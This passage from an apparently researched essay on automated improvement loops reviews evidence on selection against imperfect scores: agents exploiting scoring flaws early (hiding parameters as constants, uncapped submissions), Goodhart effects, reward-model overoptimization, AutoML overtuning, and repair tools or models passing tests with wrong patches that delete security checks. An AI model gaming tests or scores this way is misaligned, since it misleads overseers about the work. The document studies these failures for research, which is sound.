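These are mostly single runs that someone found interesting enough to write about, and none includes a count of proposals by type and round. Still, they are poor evidence that loops drift towards bold or destructive changes. The late proposals they describe are small and easy to undo, and the main danger is that the loop will keep a change that scored well by luck. The clearest exception is Codex's blend of dozens of models, which was a much larger change, though it too was a way of fitting the validation data more closely.

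### What if cheating is the easy improvement?

The argument depends on honest gains coming first and exploits later. But if cheating takes less work than honest improvement, it is also an easy gain, and the loop should find it near the start. An exploit that one proposal in five would use takes five rounds to find on average, however many honest improvements remain.

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's agents exploited flaws in the scoring four times, usually within a single round. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. The first session produced a network with five parameters. In the next, an agent cut the count to one in two and a half minutes by rewriting the other four as constants in the program, where the scorer didn't count them. On another problem, the scoring formula gave partial credit for near misses, and an unconfirmed solution outscored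 a confirmed one. The other two came from a search for undiscovered planets in telescope data. Agents first submitted instrument glitches as planets. After the operator tightened the rules, one agent submitted 240 single dips in brightness because that category had no cap on credit.

Other evidence also points to early exploits. In the early version of SpecBench, the share of tasks with a misleading speed-up at step 10 was already almost half the share at step 100. In a pilot by Zhong and colleagues, agents could reach the test data and the scoring code, and they cheated severely on 5 of 12 tasks. After the researchers put the test data out of reach and standardized the tasks, their auditors found no severe cheating in the main 12-hour runs. The temptation to cheat therefore seems to be present from the start rather than to build up over a long plateau.

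These cases count against using a run's length to measure its danger, but they don't refute the idea that exploits are more likely when honest gains are scarce. All four *Infinity Machine* exploits happened where honest progress was rare or had stopped. The adding network was already tiny, the agents never found a genuine improvement on the partial-credit problem, and the planet search found one unconfirmed candidate among about 17,000 stars. Four cases from one system are limited evidence, but they suggest that honest gains can be scarce from the first round, in which case the loop has no safe early period.

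If nobody fixes the scoring, the early exploit may also be the last, since its inflated score is hard to beat. But if the owner fixes each flaw as it appears, any later exploits will tend to be the ones that were hardest to find.

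## What long selection on an imperfect score does, and the evidence from AutoML

A loop's scores can be misleading even if no agent discovers a flaw in the scoring. When a score contains random error, a search that compares enough candidates will find one that looks better than it is. The mathematics of this effect makes premises 2 and 3 precise by showing how much of a high score is real after a long search, and when further searching makes the work worse.

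### The best of many tries

Suppose an agent proposes ten changes that make no difference, and each score includes a normally distributed random error. On average, the highest-scoring one will look better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations of that error. With 100 such changes the figure is 2.5, and with 1,000 it is 3.2. It grows very slowly but without limit, roughly like $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ when the number of changes $n$ is large.

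Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value on average, even when every individual estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated by chance. They call this average gap the expected disappointment.

An option can disappoint its owner and still have been a good choice. If all the options are equally good, picking the luckiest one does no harm except that the owner expects too much of it, as with the random seed in autoresearch. If the options differ a lot, the best one usually gets the highest estimate anyway. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart, measured in standard deviations of the error. At a distance of zero, the expected disappointment is 0.85. At a distance of one, it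 is 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At a distance of three, it is 0.07, and the choice is right 98% of the time. Selection therefore makes the owner overestimate the chosen option most when the candidates are close together, as late proposals usually are, judging by the shrinking gains in the AutoSOTA logs.

A loop like autoresearch keeps a change only if it beats the best score so far. If the scores were pure noise, the chance that the $t$-th measurement is the best yet would be $1/t$. Starting from one measurement of the original program, the loop would keep about two worthless changes from the first ten proposals, four from the first 100 and six from the first 700. In a run of that length, Karpathy's agent found 20 changes that also helped a larger model, so luck can't explain most of them. But pure noise would also produce improvements that come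 quickly at first and then become rare.

Each lucky score raises the bar for the next one, so the rate $x$ of lucky "improvements" falls during the run even if the owner does nothing. The bad share of what the loop keeps, $x/(g+x)$, therefore grows only if the rate $g$ of genuine gains falls proportionally faster.

How much of an apparent gain should the owner believe? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the answer for a simple case. Let $G$ be the true effect of a proposal and $Z$ an independent error, both normal with mean zero, so that the measured effect is $M = G + Z$. Then

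$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_Z^2}\, m .$$

If the standard deviation of the true effects is three times that of the error, 90% of a measured gain is real on average. If it is only 0.3 times that of the error, 8% is real. When a loop moves from the first case to the second, its measured gains become mostly error, even though the scoring has not changed.

In this model, a higher score still always means a higher expected true value. Searching for longer raises the true value by less than the score suggests, but it does no harm. That conclusion depends on the average proposal being neutral, but most edits to a well-tuned program probably make it worse. Suppose the average late proposal lowers the true value by one standard deviation of the score's error, and true effects vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the same units. If the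 current version's score is accurate, a proposal that appears to gain one unit will on average lose about 0.8. So noise alone can cause a loop that starts from a good program to make it worse.

### Errors that grow with the search

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this can happen, and call the effect of noise *regressional*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better players, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best.

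In the *extremal* form, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. It may be accurate on every ordinary day, but anyone using it to find the windiest place will rely on its worst readings. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for language models. If longer answers were better in all the examples a scoring model learned from, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping.

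Repeated measurement reduces noise but does not correct extremal error. Averaging ten runs of a script reduces the influence of a lucky seed, but if the script learns quickly for five minutes and badly afterwards, all ten five-minute runs will give the same misleading score. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal error is also harder to foresee, because the behaviour can change sharply at a point that nobody has yet observed.

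Manheim and Garrabrant also describe *causal* and *adversarial* forms. The causal form includes setting the measure directly, as when a teacher changes students' grades. The adding network that hid its parameters from the scorer looks like another example. The adversarial form involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who set the measure. The formulas in this section don't cover a search that manipulates the scoring.

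The harm from extremal error depends on the size of the rare, large errors. Suppose candidates' true values are normal with a standard deviation of one, and the score is exact except for a bug that adds 10 points to one candidate in 1,000. The top scorer's true value averages 1.5 among ten candidates and 2.3 among 100, but it drops to 1.4 among 1,000 and 0.9 among 3,000. By then at least one candidate has probably triggered the bug, and a candidate that triggers it wins whatever its true value. In an even larger search, several candidates trigger the bug and the best of them wins, so the winner's average true value slowly rises again.

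If errors can be ever larger, there may be no recovery. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ an independent error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if $X$ has a sufficiently heavier tail than $V$, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

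If the errors have heavy enough tails, candidates with extremely high scores are on average no better than candidates picked at random, because a very high score nearly always comes from one huge error. With sufficiently light tails, the expected true value instead grows without limit as the score threshold rises, provided that true values have no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a *lower* true value.

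Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to score text in place of human raters, and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would score abnormally high, but found only modest increases. This is reassuring for those two models, although the tests measured the scores and not the errors in them. The result about light tails also assumes that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes the problem formally without that assumption.

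Some scores used in improvement loops look more exposed to exploits than others. A measured speed has no obvious ceiling, so a timing bug could make a program appear 1,000 times faster. The share of tests passed can't exceed 100%, which rules out the limiting case in the theorem. But a ceiling doesn't prevent exploits, as the lookup table in SpecBench showed.

### The best-of-n law

Gao and colleagues also measured how the true reward changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. A language model then wrote $n$ answers to each prompt, and a proxy selected the one it scored highest.

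The true reward of the chosen answers, relative to an average answer, followed the curve

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}} .$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model normally writes, while $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| Candidates ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | True reward ($R$) |
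|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The true reward peaks near $n = 147$ candidates, and by about 24 million the gain from selection has fallen to zero. The decline is slow at first, and selecting from almost seven times as many candidates as at the peak loses only 5% of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$.

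Independent normal noise can't produce such a peak when all candidates come from the same source. Gao and colleagues therefore expect extremal error to cause most of the decline, as the chosen answers become less like those the proxy learned from. Consistent with this, $b$ was smaller for larger proxies. More training data also helped, although the relationship was less regular.

An improvement loop builds each proposal on earlier winners, while best-of-$n$ always draws from the same language model, so $n$ shouldn't be read as the number of rounds in a loop. Even a huge $n$ moves the output only a short distance from what that model usually produces. The 2022 study's closest match to a loop is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself in many small steps to raise the proxy's score. There $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and the reward followed a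 different curve, $d(a - b \ln d)$. A loop might likewise pass its peak after far fewer rounds than the table suggests. Gao and colleagues also warned that their laws might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not. Today's coding agents can, so the law is now more useful for describing passive selection than for forecasting how agents will behave.

Later studies found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked at methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic in $d^2$. The "true" score in this study was GPT-4's judgement of which answers were better.

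The most recent study asks how far selection can usefully go with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the best achievable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K = d^2$ is the amount of selection. The reason for the first term is that comparisons only carry information about the answers they include, so a policy has no basis for preferring any other answer. Beyond about $K = \ln M$, more selection has nothing left to work with. For best-of-$n$, this means that the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the data.

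They tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, with up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The peak reward followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, though $\ln M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. In the simplified model, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

For an improvement loop, the counterpart of $M$ is presumably the amount of information in the score, such as the number of test cases. If so, the risk depends on how long the run is relative to that amount. A thousand rounds could be too many for 50 test cases but safe for 50,000.

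### Selection without an agent

AutoML programs automatically choose a machine-learning model and its settings. A conventional one picks settings from a fixed set of options, trains a model with them, scores it on validation data and repeats. It can't tamper with the scoring or become more likely to break rules, so if its results get worse over a long run, selection alone is the cause. Researchers have recorded validation and test results for many thousands of these runs, so the evidence is much better than any yet available for agents.

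*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) gives a clear example of a search that goes on too long. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each from a known formula, so they could calculate the true error of any model. For each dataset, a program adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its validation error. The validation error fell throughout, but the true error, on average, fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the program fitted the settings to accidental features of the 64 examples.

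They then compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard benchmarks. The simple version had one setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the flexible version had a separate one for each input variable. The flexible version can imitate the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. Yet on eight of the 13, it had a better validation result but a worse test error, although a few of the differences were tiny. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible version's test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple one. On an image dataset with 1,300 examples, the flexible version did better, with 2.2% compared with 3.0%.

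More freedom therefore helped when there was enough data to guide it and did harm when there wasn't. An agent that can rewrite a whole training script has far more freedom than a program with 13 settings. This is a reason to expect agents to overfit more, but not proof, because they also bring knowledge of which changes usually work.

The largest study of the problem is by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. At each point in a run, the *incumbent* is the setting with the best validation result so far. Overtuning is the amount by which the current incumbent's test error exceeds that of the best incumbent the run has had:

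$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{s \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda_s^*),$$

where $\lambda_t^*$ is the incumbent after $t$ tries. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the starting point. Suppose the test error starts at 20%, falls to 10% and ends at 12%. The overtuning is two percentage points and the relative overtuning is 0.2, so the run has lost a fifth of its progress. A value above one means that the final choice is worse than the starting point.

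This definition does not count the gap between an incumbent's validation error and its test error. Such a gap is necessary for overtuning but not sufficient. If validation understates every setting's error by two points, the ranking stays the same and the program still picks the best one.

Schneider and colleagues applied the definition to published data from seven large studies, which covered neural networks, decision-tree methods and other models on many datasets. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their progress. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first or default setting. The rates differed greatly between studies. One showed almost no overtuning, while two showed overtuning in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

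These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved the test result by at least 0.001, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. The exclusion is reasonable because dividing by an improvement close to zero gives meaningless values. But it removes the runs most relevant to a loop on a long plateau, in which the starting point was already as good as anything the search selected and any lasting change could only be neutral or harmful.

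One of the seven studies allows a direct test of whether longer runs are worse. It includes 14,400 random searches of 500 tries each, on datasets of 500 to 5,000 examples. Schneider and colleagues modeled the chance of overtuning at each point in these runs. According to the fitted curve, the odds of overtuning roughly doubled between the start and the 250th try, then barely changed up to the 500th. Among runs with some overtuning, the relative loss was about 20% larger at the end than at the start.

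This levelling off is probably due to the $1/t$ rule. In a random search, every try comes from the same distribution, so try $t$ has a $1/t$ chance of becoming the new incumbent, whatever the mix of skill and luck in the scores. Between tries 250 and 500, the incumbent changes only 0.7 times on average, which leaves little opportunity for new mistakes. A loop that builds on its own winners isn't guaranteed this slowdown, because its proposals change as the work changes.

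Some AutoML programs use Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of past results and uses it to choose the next setting. Two such programs overtuned slightly more often than random search, but the losses were about a quarter smaller. Learning from past scores didn't make long searches worse overall, at least for this kind of program.

The amount of data and the flexibility of the model mattered more. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Stopping the search early helped less than one might expect, perhaps because it also prevents the program from finding better settings.

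### What happened on Kaggle

Machine-learning competitions should show clearly whether repeated selection against the same data is always harmful. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Each competition splits its test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants can submit predictions many times and see their public score each time, but they see their private score, which decides the winner, only after the deadline. If entrants fitted their models to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

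Overfitting was generally absent or small. Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 competitions scored by accuracy, and the public and private results matched well in nearly all of them, even one with 35,247 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest competitions, where overfitting should be worst, the results differed by at most about one percentage point. In one of those four, the top entries did better on the private part.

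A more sensitive statistical test did find differences too large to be due to chance in many competitions, especially among top entries, so there was probably some overfitting. But it was too small to affect the conclusions people drew from the results. The five clear exceptions had unusual test sets. One had only 90 public examples, another drew all its data from seven people, and a third was not split at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

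The optimizer's curse explains why the size of the test set matters so much. For a model that is 90% accurate, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 test examples and 3.2 points with 90. The best of 1,000 equally good models would therefore score about one point above its true accuracy on the large test set and about ten points above it on the small one. The overestimate is smaller in most real searches, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes and so don't count as independent tries.

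This also reconciles the Kaggle results with those of Cawley and Talbot, who used 64 examples per dataset. Selection against the same data for thousands of rounds can be nearly harmless if the test set is large and representative and the candidates differ by more than the remaining noise. A large test set removes only one source of noise, however. More validation text would not have removed the differences between random seeds in The New Guard's overnight run. (Methods for protecting a held-out set from repeated use come up in the section on what keeps risk from rising.)

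Unlike many agents, Kaggle entrants also never saw the correct answers, couldn't change the scoring program, and knew that a private score would decide the prize. Codex could see the answers to its test recordings of Quran verses, and more recordings would not have stopped it from copying them. The competitions are good evidence that honest search causes little overfitting on a large test set, but they provide almost no evidence about searches with access to the answers.

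### From a worse result to a dangerous one

The failures in the AutoML studies all made a model less accurate. An owner who tunes for too long may end up with 12% error instead of 10%, or with a model worse than the default. That wastes time and money, but it doesn't delete files, leak data or disable a safeguard. In the expected harm $p_t c_t$, overtuning can raise the chance $p_t$ that a kept change is bad while the consequence $c_t$ stays very small.

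Even the worst theoretical results concern lost value, which need not cause harm. Kwa and colleagues call a search "catastrophic" when its result is no better than not searching. For a loop that tunes a language model, that means getting back the original model with a misleadingly high score. The best-of-$n$ curve does fall below zero if extended far enough, which means results worse than the starting point. How much worse depends on what the candidates can do, which can't be determined from a score.

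*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It notes that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and that people can usually fix the objective afterwards. It then proves that, under certain conditions, an AI that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes in a complex environment tends to cause a catastrophe once it is capable enough. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from pursuing the wrong goal very competently. Limiting the AI's capability by the right amount even gives valuable results, much as the best-of-$n$ curve rises to a useful peak before it declines.

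A random search over learning rates is far from that kind of danger, however many rounds it runs. The main exception is when someone relies on the inflated score. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model because of an impressive validation result could harm patients, even if the tuning program only picked the best of 10,000 settings. The harm then comes from the decision to use the model, and a test on fresh data before adoption would prevent most of it. A loop whose proposals can change files, permissions or tests can do damage before anyone decides to use its results.

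## Automated program repair: wrong fixes that pass the tests

Automated repair tools can make this more dangerous kind of change. They edit a program's code until its tests pass, and their edits can remove a security check as easily as fix a bug. Researchers have studied the resulting patches for more than a decade, and can often tell which are wrong by comparing them with a human programmer's earlier fix for the same bug.

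Much of this research concerns *generate-and-validate* repair. The user supplies a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. The tool then works in four steps:

1. It runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. Statements that run in failing tests but seldom in passing ones are the main suspects.
2. It generates edits to the suspect statements, for instance by tightening a condition, swapping one variable for another, copying a line from elsewhere in the program or deleting something.
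3. It runs the tests on each edited version.
4. It accepts an edit that passes them all.

An edit that a repair tool accepts is called a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. Unlike autoresearch, a repair tool often stops at the first edit it accepts.

### Passing the tests by deleting code

Suppose a shop gives 10% off to customers who have a valid discount code:

```python
def price(total, code, today):
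    if code.expires <= today:
        return total
    return total * 0.9
```

A code should still work on its last day, but `<=` rejects it. The shop has two tests. The test with a code that expires next month passes, and the test with a code that expires today fails. The correct fix is to change `<=` to `<`. Deleting the `if` statement also makes both tests pass, because neither uses an expired code, but it lets customers use expired codes indefinitely.

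Many other wrong edits pass too, such as making the condition always false or comparing the expiry date with any fixed date in the past. A third test, with a code that expired last year, would catch the deletion but not a comparison with yesterday's date.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published patches of three repair tools and found that the tools mostly worked by deleting code. The best known, GenProg, mutates and recombines code at random. Its developers had reported repairing 55 of 105 bugs, but it had correctly fixed only two. Only 110 of its 414 patches actually passed the tests, and 104 of those had the same effect as a single deletion.

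Some of the deletions were dangerous. The image library libtiff had a faulty check for integer overflow. The check rejected valid input in one test, and no test required it to reject bad input, so the tools removed it. This reopened an old vulnerability that allowed a remote attacker to run code. Another deletion left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

GenProg has no concept of security and can't become more reckless. Removing a check was one of the easiest ways to pass the tests. To show that even a very simple tool could do this, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg. Kali's patches were correct for three of the bugs.

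GenProg accepted its other 304 patches because the testing was faulty. Most of the libtiff tests checked only that the program exited normally, and ignored its output. For php, a programming language, the script that judged each patch was itself written in php and ran on the patched version. A patch that crashed php could therefore crash the script too, and GenProg counted that as a pass. Only 29 of its 196 php patches actually passed every test. A random search had found, by chance, edits that disabled their own check, which is the danger premise 5 describes.

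### Rare correct patches

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) measured how rare correct patches are, using two tools, SPR and Prophet. Both choose from the same candidate edits but try them in different orders. SPR orders the edits by hand-written rules, while Prophet orders them by how likely they are to be correct, which it learned to estimate from past human fixes.

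The study used 69 real defects from eight open-source programs. Long and Rinard defined 16 search spaces for each defect, 1,104 in all, by varying the number of suspect statements from 100 to 2,000 and switching two sets of extra edits on or off. For 45 defects, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. They ran both tools on the other 24 defects in all 16 spaces, for a total of 768 runs of up to 12 hours each.

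For 15 of those 24 defects, no search space contained more than one correct patch, and the most for any defect was four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds to a thousand times more common than correct ones. For php they were only tens of times more common, and for three php defects every patch that passed the tests was correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's 8,471 tests, compared with between 12 and 773 for the other programs.

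Widening the search made more correct patches available, but the tools often found fewer of them. These are Prophet's results for the 24 defects:

| | Standard space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| A correct patch exists in the space | 19 | 24 |
| Prophet finds a correct patch first | 15 | 6 |
| Prophet finds a wrong plausible patch first | 7 | 11 |
| Prophet finds nothing in 12 hours | 2 | 7 |

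One reason is that the largest space had at least 12 times as many candidates, so Prophet often ran out of time before it reached a plausible one. The other is that if a wrong patch passes the tests first, the tool accepts it, even if a correct patch is further down the list.

The php results show the effect of blocking alone. Long and Rinard extended Prophet's standard search space with more kinds of conditions, including "less than" and "greater than". The number of php defects for which the first plausible patch was correct then fell from ten to seven. Every run found a plausible patch, with or without the extension, so wrong patches caused all three losses. In the other programs, the same extension increased the number of plausible patches Prophet found from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones fell from seven to six.

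Weak tests also make the time problem worse. A tool can discard a bad patch as soon as one test fails, but it has to run the whole test suite on a plausible one.

Prophet's learned ranking made correct patches easier to find. Outside php, in the standard search space, a developer who reviewed up to ten of Prophet's patches per defect would find a correct one for five defects in Prophet's order, compared with an average of about two in random order. Plausible patches all pass the tests, so the improvement came from information that the test results don't contain.

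### Stronger tests and forbidden edits

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tested repair tools on 998 buggy versions of six small programs that students had written for a course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The tools used one set, and the researchers held out the other to judge the patches. GenProg's median patch passed every test the tool had used but only 75% of the held-out ones. Patches were worse when the tools had fewer tests.

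Another of the tools, TrpAutoRepair, was more likely to do damage when the program was already good. If the original program passed most of its tests, the patched version often did worse than the original on the held-out tests. This matters for improvement loops because a successful loop spends its later rounds editing a program that already works well. GenProg didn't show the same pattern, but its patches did little to improve good programs. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and Smith and colleagues found that the tools did no worse than the students.

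Adding tests removes wrong patches but doesn't create correct ones. Qi and colleagues wrote new tests to expose GenProg's wrong patches, then ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none.

Automatically generated tests help with only part of the problem. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes patches that fix a bug incompletely from patches that break something else. A test generator usually records the current program's behavior as correct. The resulting tests protect features that already work, and they reduced new breakage for 16 of 19 affected bugs. They did little to prevent incomplete fixes, because the generator has no information about what the buggy part of the program should do.

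Another remedy is to forbid suspicious edits, even if they pass the tests. In *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016) looked for features that wrong patches share and correct ones almost never have. From these they derived seven rules, which forbid edits such as deleting an error exit, deleting a whole `if` statement or loop, inserting an early return, and adding a condition that is always true or always false.

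The rule about conditions matters because a tool can disable code without deleting it, and a rule against deletion alone would not catch that. About 39% of SPR's wrong patches added a condition that could never be true, which switched off the code that depended on it.

On one benchmark, the rules reduced SPR's output from 87 patches to 54. All 33 discarded patches were wrong, but SPR found no correct patches on that benchmark, so the rules could not have discarded any correct ones. On a second benchmark, the number of bugs SPR fixed correctly rose from 12 to 13, while the number for GenProg fell from 3 to 2. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* describes a similar test on 14 Java bugs, in which the number of plausible patches fell from 67 to 29.

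For most bugs, the tools still ended up with a wrong patch. GenProg produced only a wrong patch for 70 bugs across both benchmarks, down from 73, but in 19 cases the new patch removed less of the program than the old one. The rules seem to have reduced the damage from a bad patch more than the chance of getting one.

### Language models on SWE-bench

GenProg chose its edits almost blindly. A language model can read the bug report and the surrounding code, so many more of its passing patches are correct.

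The best-known test of this ability is SWE-bench, which takes real issues from 12 Python projects and runs the developers' tests on each AI-written patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers screened for quality. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) checked the passing patches from three AI tools on this subset.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran each project's full tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed. They then had a language model write new tests to compare each AI patch with the human fix, and the two behaved differently in 29.6% of cases. A difference isn't always a mistake, since many issues are vague about what the program should do, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged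 28.6% to be certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

The equivalent figure for GenProg was 95%. The comparison is rough because the bugs were different, but it fits the formula $x/(g+x)$, since a better source of proposals raises $g$, the rate of genuine fixes. The tools that Wang and colleagues studied are now old, and the figure for current agents could be quite different.

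Some of the wrong patches closely resemble the old ones. The algebra library SymPy has a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. The check also rejected ordinary points when a setting called `evaluate` was off. One AI tool fixed this by skipping the check whenever the setting was off. The tests passed, but the library now accepted imaginary coordinates when `evaluate` was off.

Any such count depends on how researchers decide what is wrong. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, re-examined 638 patches from 14 older repair tools and found ten wrong ones that the tools' own developers had labelled correct. In another case, three tools produced an identical patch. One team called it correct, another called it wrong, and the third couldn't decide. (After some discussion by email, they agreed that it was correct.)

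Stronger tests give a higher estimate of how many passing patches on SWE-bench are wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the SWE-ABS project strengthened the tests and rejected 19.7% of the AI patches that had passed the originals. Rajan separately tested how many tasks had tests that a wrong patch could pass. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks, and at least one passed on 14 of them.

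Across 134 AI systems, the pass rate was also about 14 percentage points higher on those 14 tasks than on the other 35, after adjusting for how hard human programmers had rated each task. Wrong patches may account for part of that gap. But tasks with weak tests could also be easier in ways the ratings missed, and 14 tasks from two projects are a small sample.

Repairing the tests is also difficult. When Rajan had a language model write additional tests, 65 of 105 failed on the correct solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used a more careful procedure on SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two families of language models looked for wrong patches among those that passed, and an example of each patch going wrong became a new test. The researchers kept a test only if the correct solution and every patch the models had not labelled wrong passed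 it. This gave 493 new tests for 143 tasks. But when two people checked 15 of the patches labelled wrong, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed that 12 were.

### Do more attempts make it worse?

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the more attempts a language model had at a programming problem, the larger the share of accepted solutions that were wrong. It measured this on HumanEval+, a set of small Python problems with extra tests that catch subtle bugs. The share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for Code Llama. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so further attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong solution has serious consequences, further attempts eventually do more harm than good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes in its review of such research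 that the best number of attempts is often small.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct on 100 easy problems and a 1% chance on 100 hard ones, and the tests accept 2% of wrong solutions to either kind. With one attempt per problem, about 54 solutions pass, of which 3 (6%) are wrong. With up to 100 attempts per problem, stopping at the first pass, about 195 pass, of which 65 (33%) are wrong. The share of wrong solutions rises even though later attempts at any given problem are no more likely to be wrong than the first.

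*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the same point about mathematical reasoning. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong depends on the model's ability and the checker's error rate, not on the number of samples. But on very hard problems, taking more samples lets through answers that would otherwise never have appeared.

This is a selection effect across many problems. An improvement loop usually works on one program, but its later rounds may resemble attempts at the hard problems.

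Rajan's experiment partly tests whether persistence makes a model better at finding exploits. Claude, which had been told to cheat, found wrong patches that passed the tests on nine of the 49 tasks (18%) in the first round. It then had two more rounds, using the logs of its failed attempts, and succeeded on five of the remaining 40, or roughly 6% per round. New exploits became rarer even though the model could learn from its failures, probably because it had already exploited the tasks with the weakest tests. Total exposure grew with the number of rounds, as expected if risk accumulates, but the risk per round did not rise.

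None of these experiments follows a single loop through hundreds of rounds of edits to the same program. Long and Rinard's study, which has the most detailed data, varied how *widely* the tools searched, not how *long*. Prophet ranks all its candidates together, so widening the search put new wrong patches ahead of correct ones. If it had tried the new candidates only after the old ones, it would still have found the same 15 correct patches first. The fall from 15 to six therefore shows that giving a search more freedom can lead it to fewer correct patches when the tests are weak, and an agent that can edit any file has that freedom from its first round.

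*Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024) comes closer to following a run over time. Its agent, CodeRover-S, had up to three rounds for each vulnerability, with several attempts at a patch in each round. Most of the plausible patches appeared in the first round, and each later round produced fewer. These counts include plausible patches whether or not they were correct, so we can't tell from them whether late patches were wrong more often than early ones.

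## Self-play and evolutionary search: exploits that appear late

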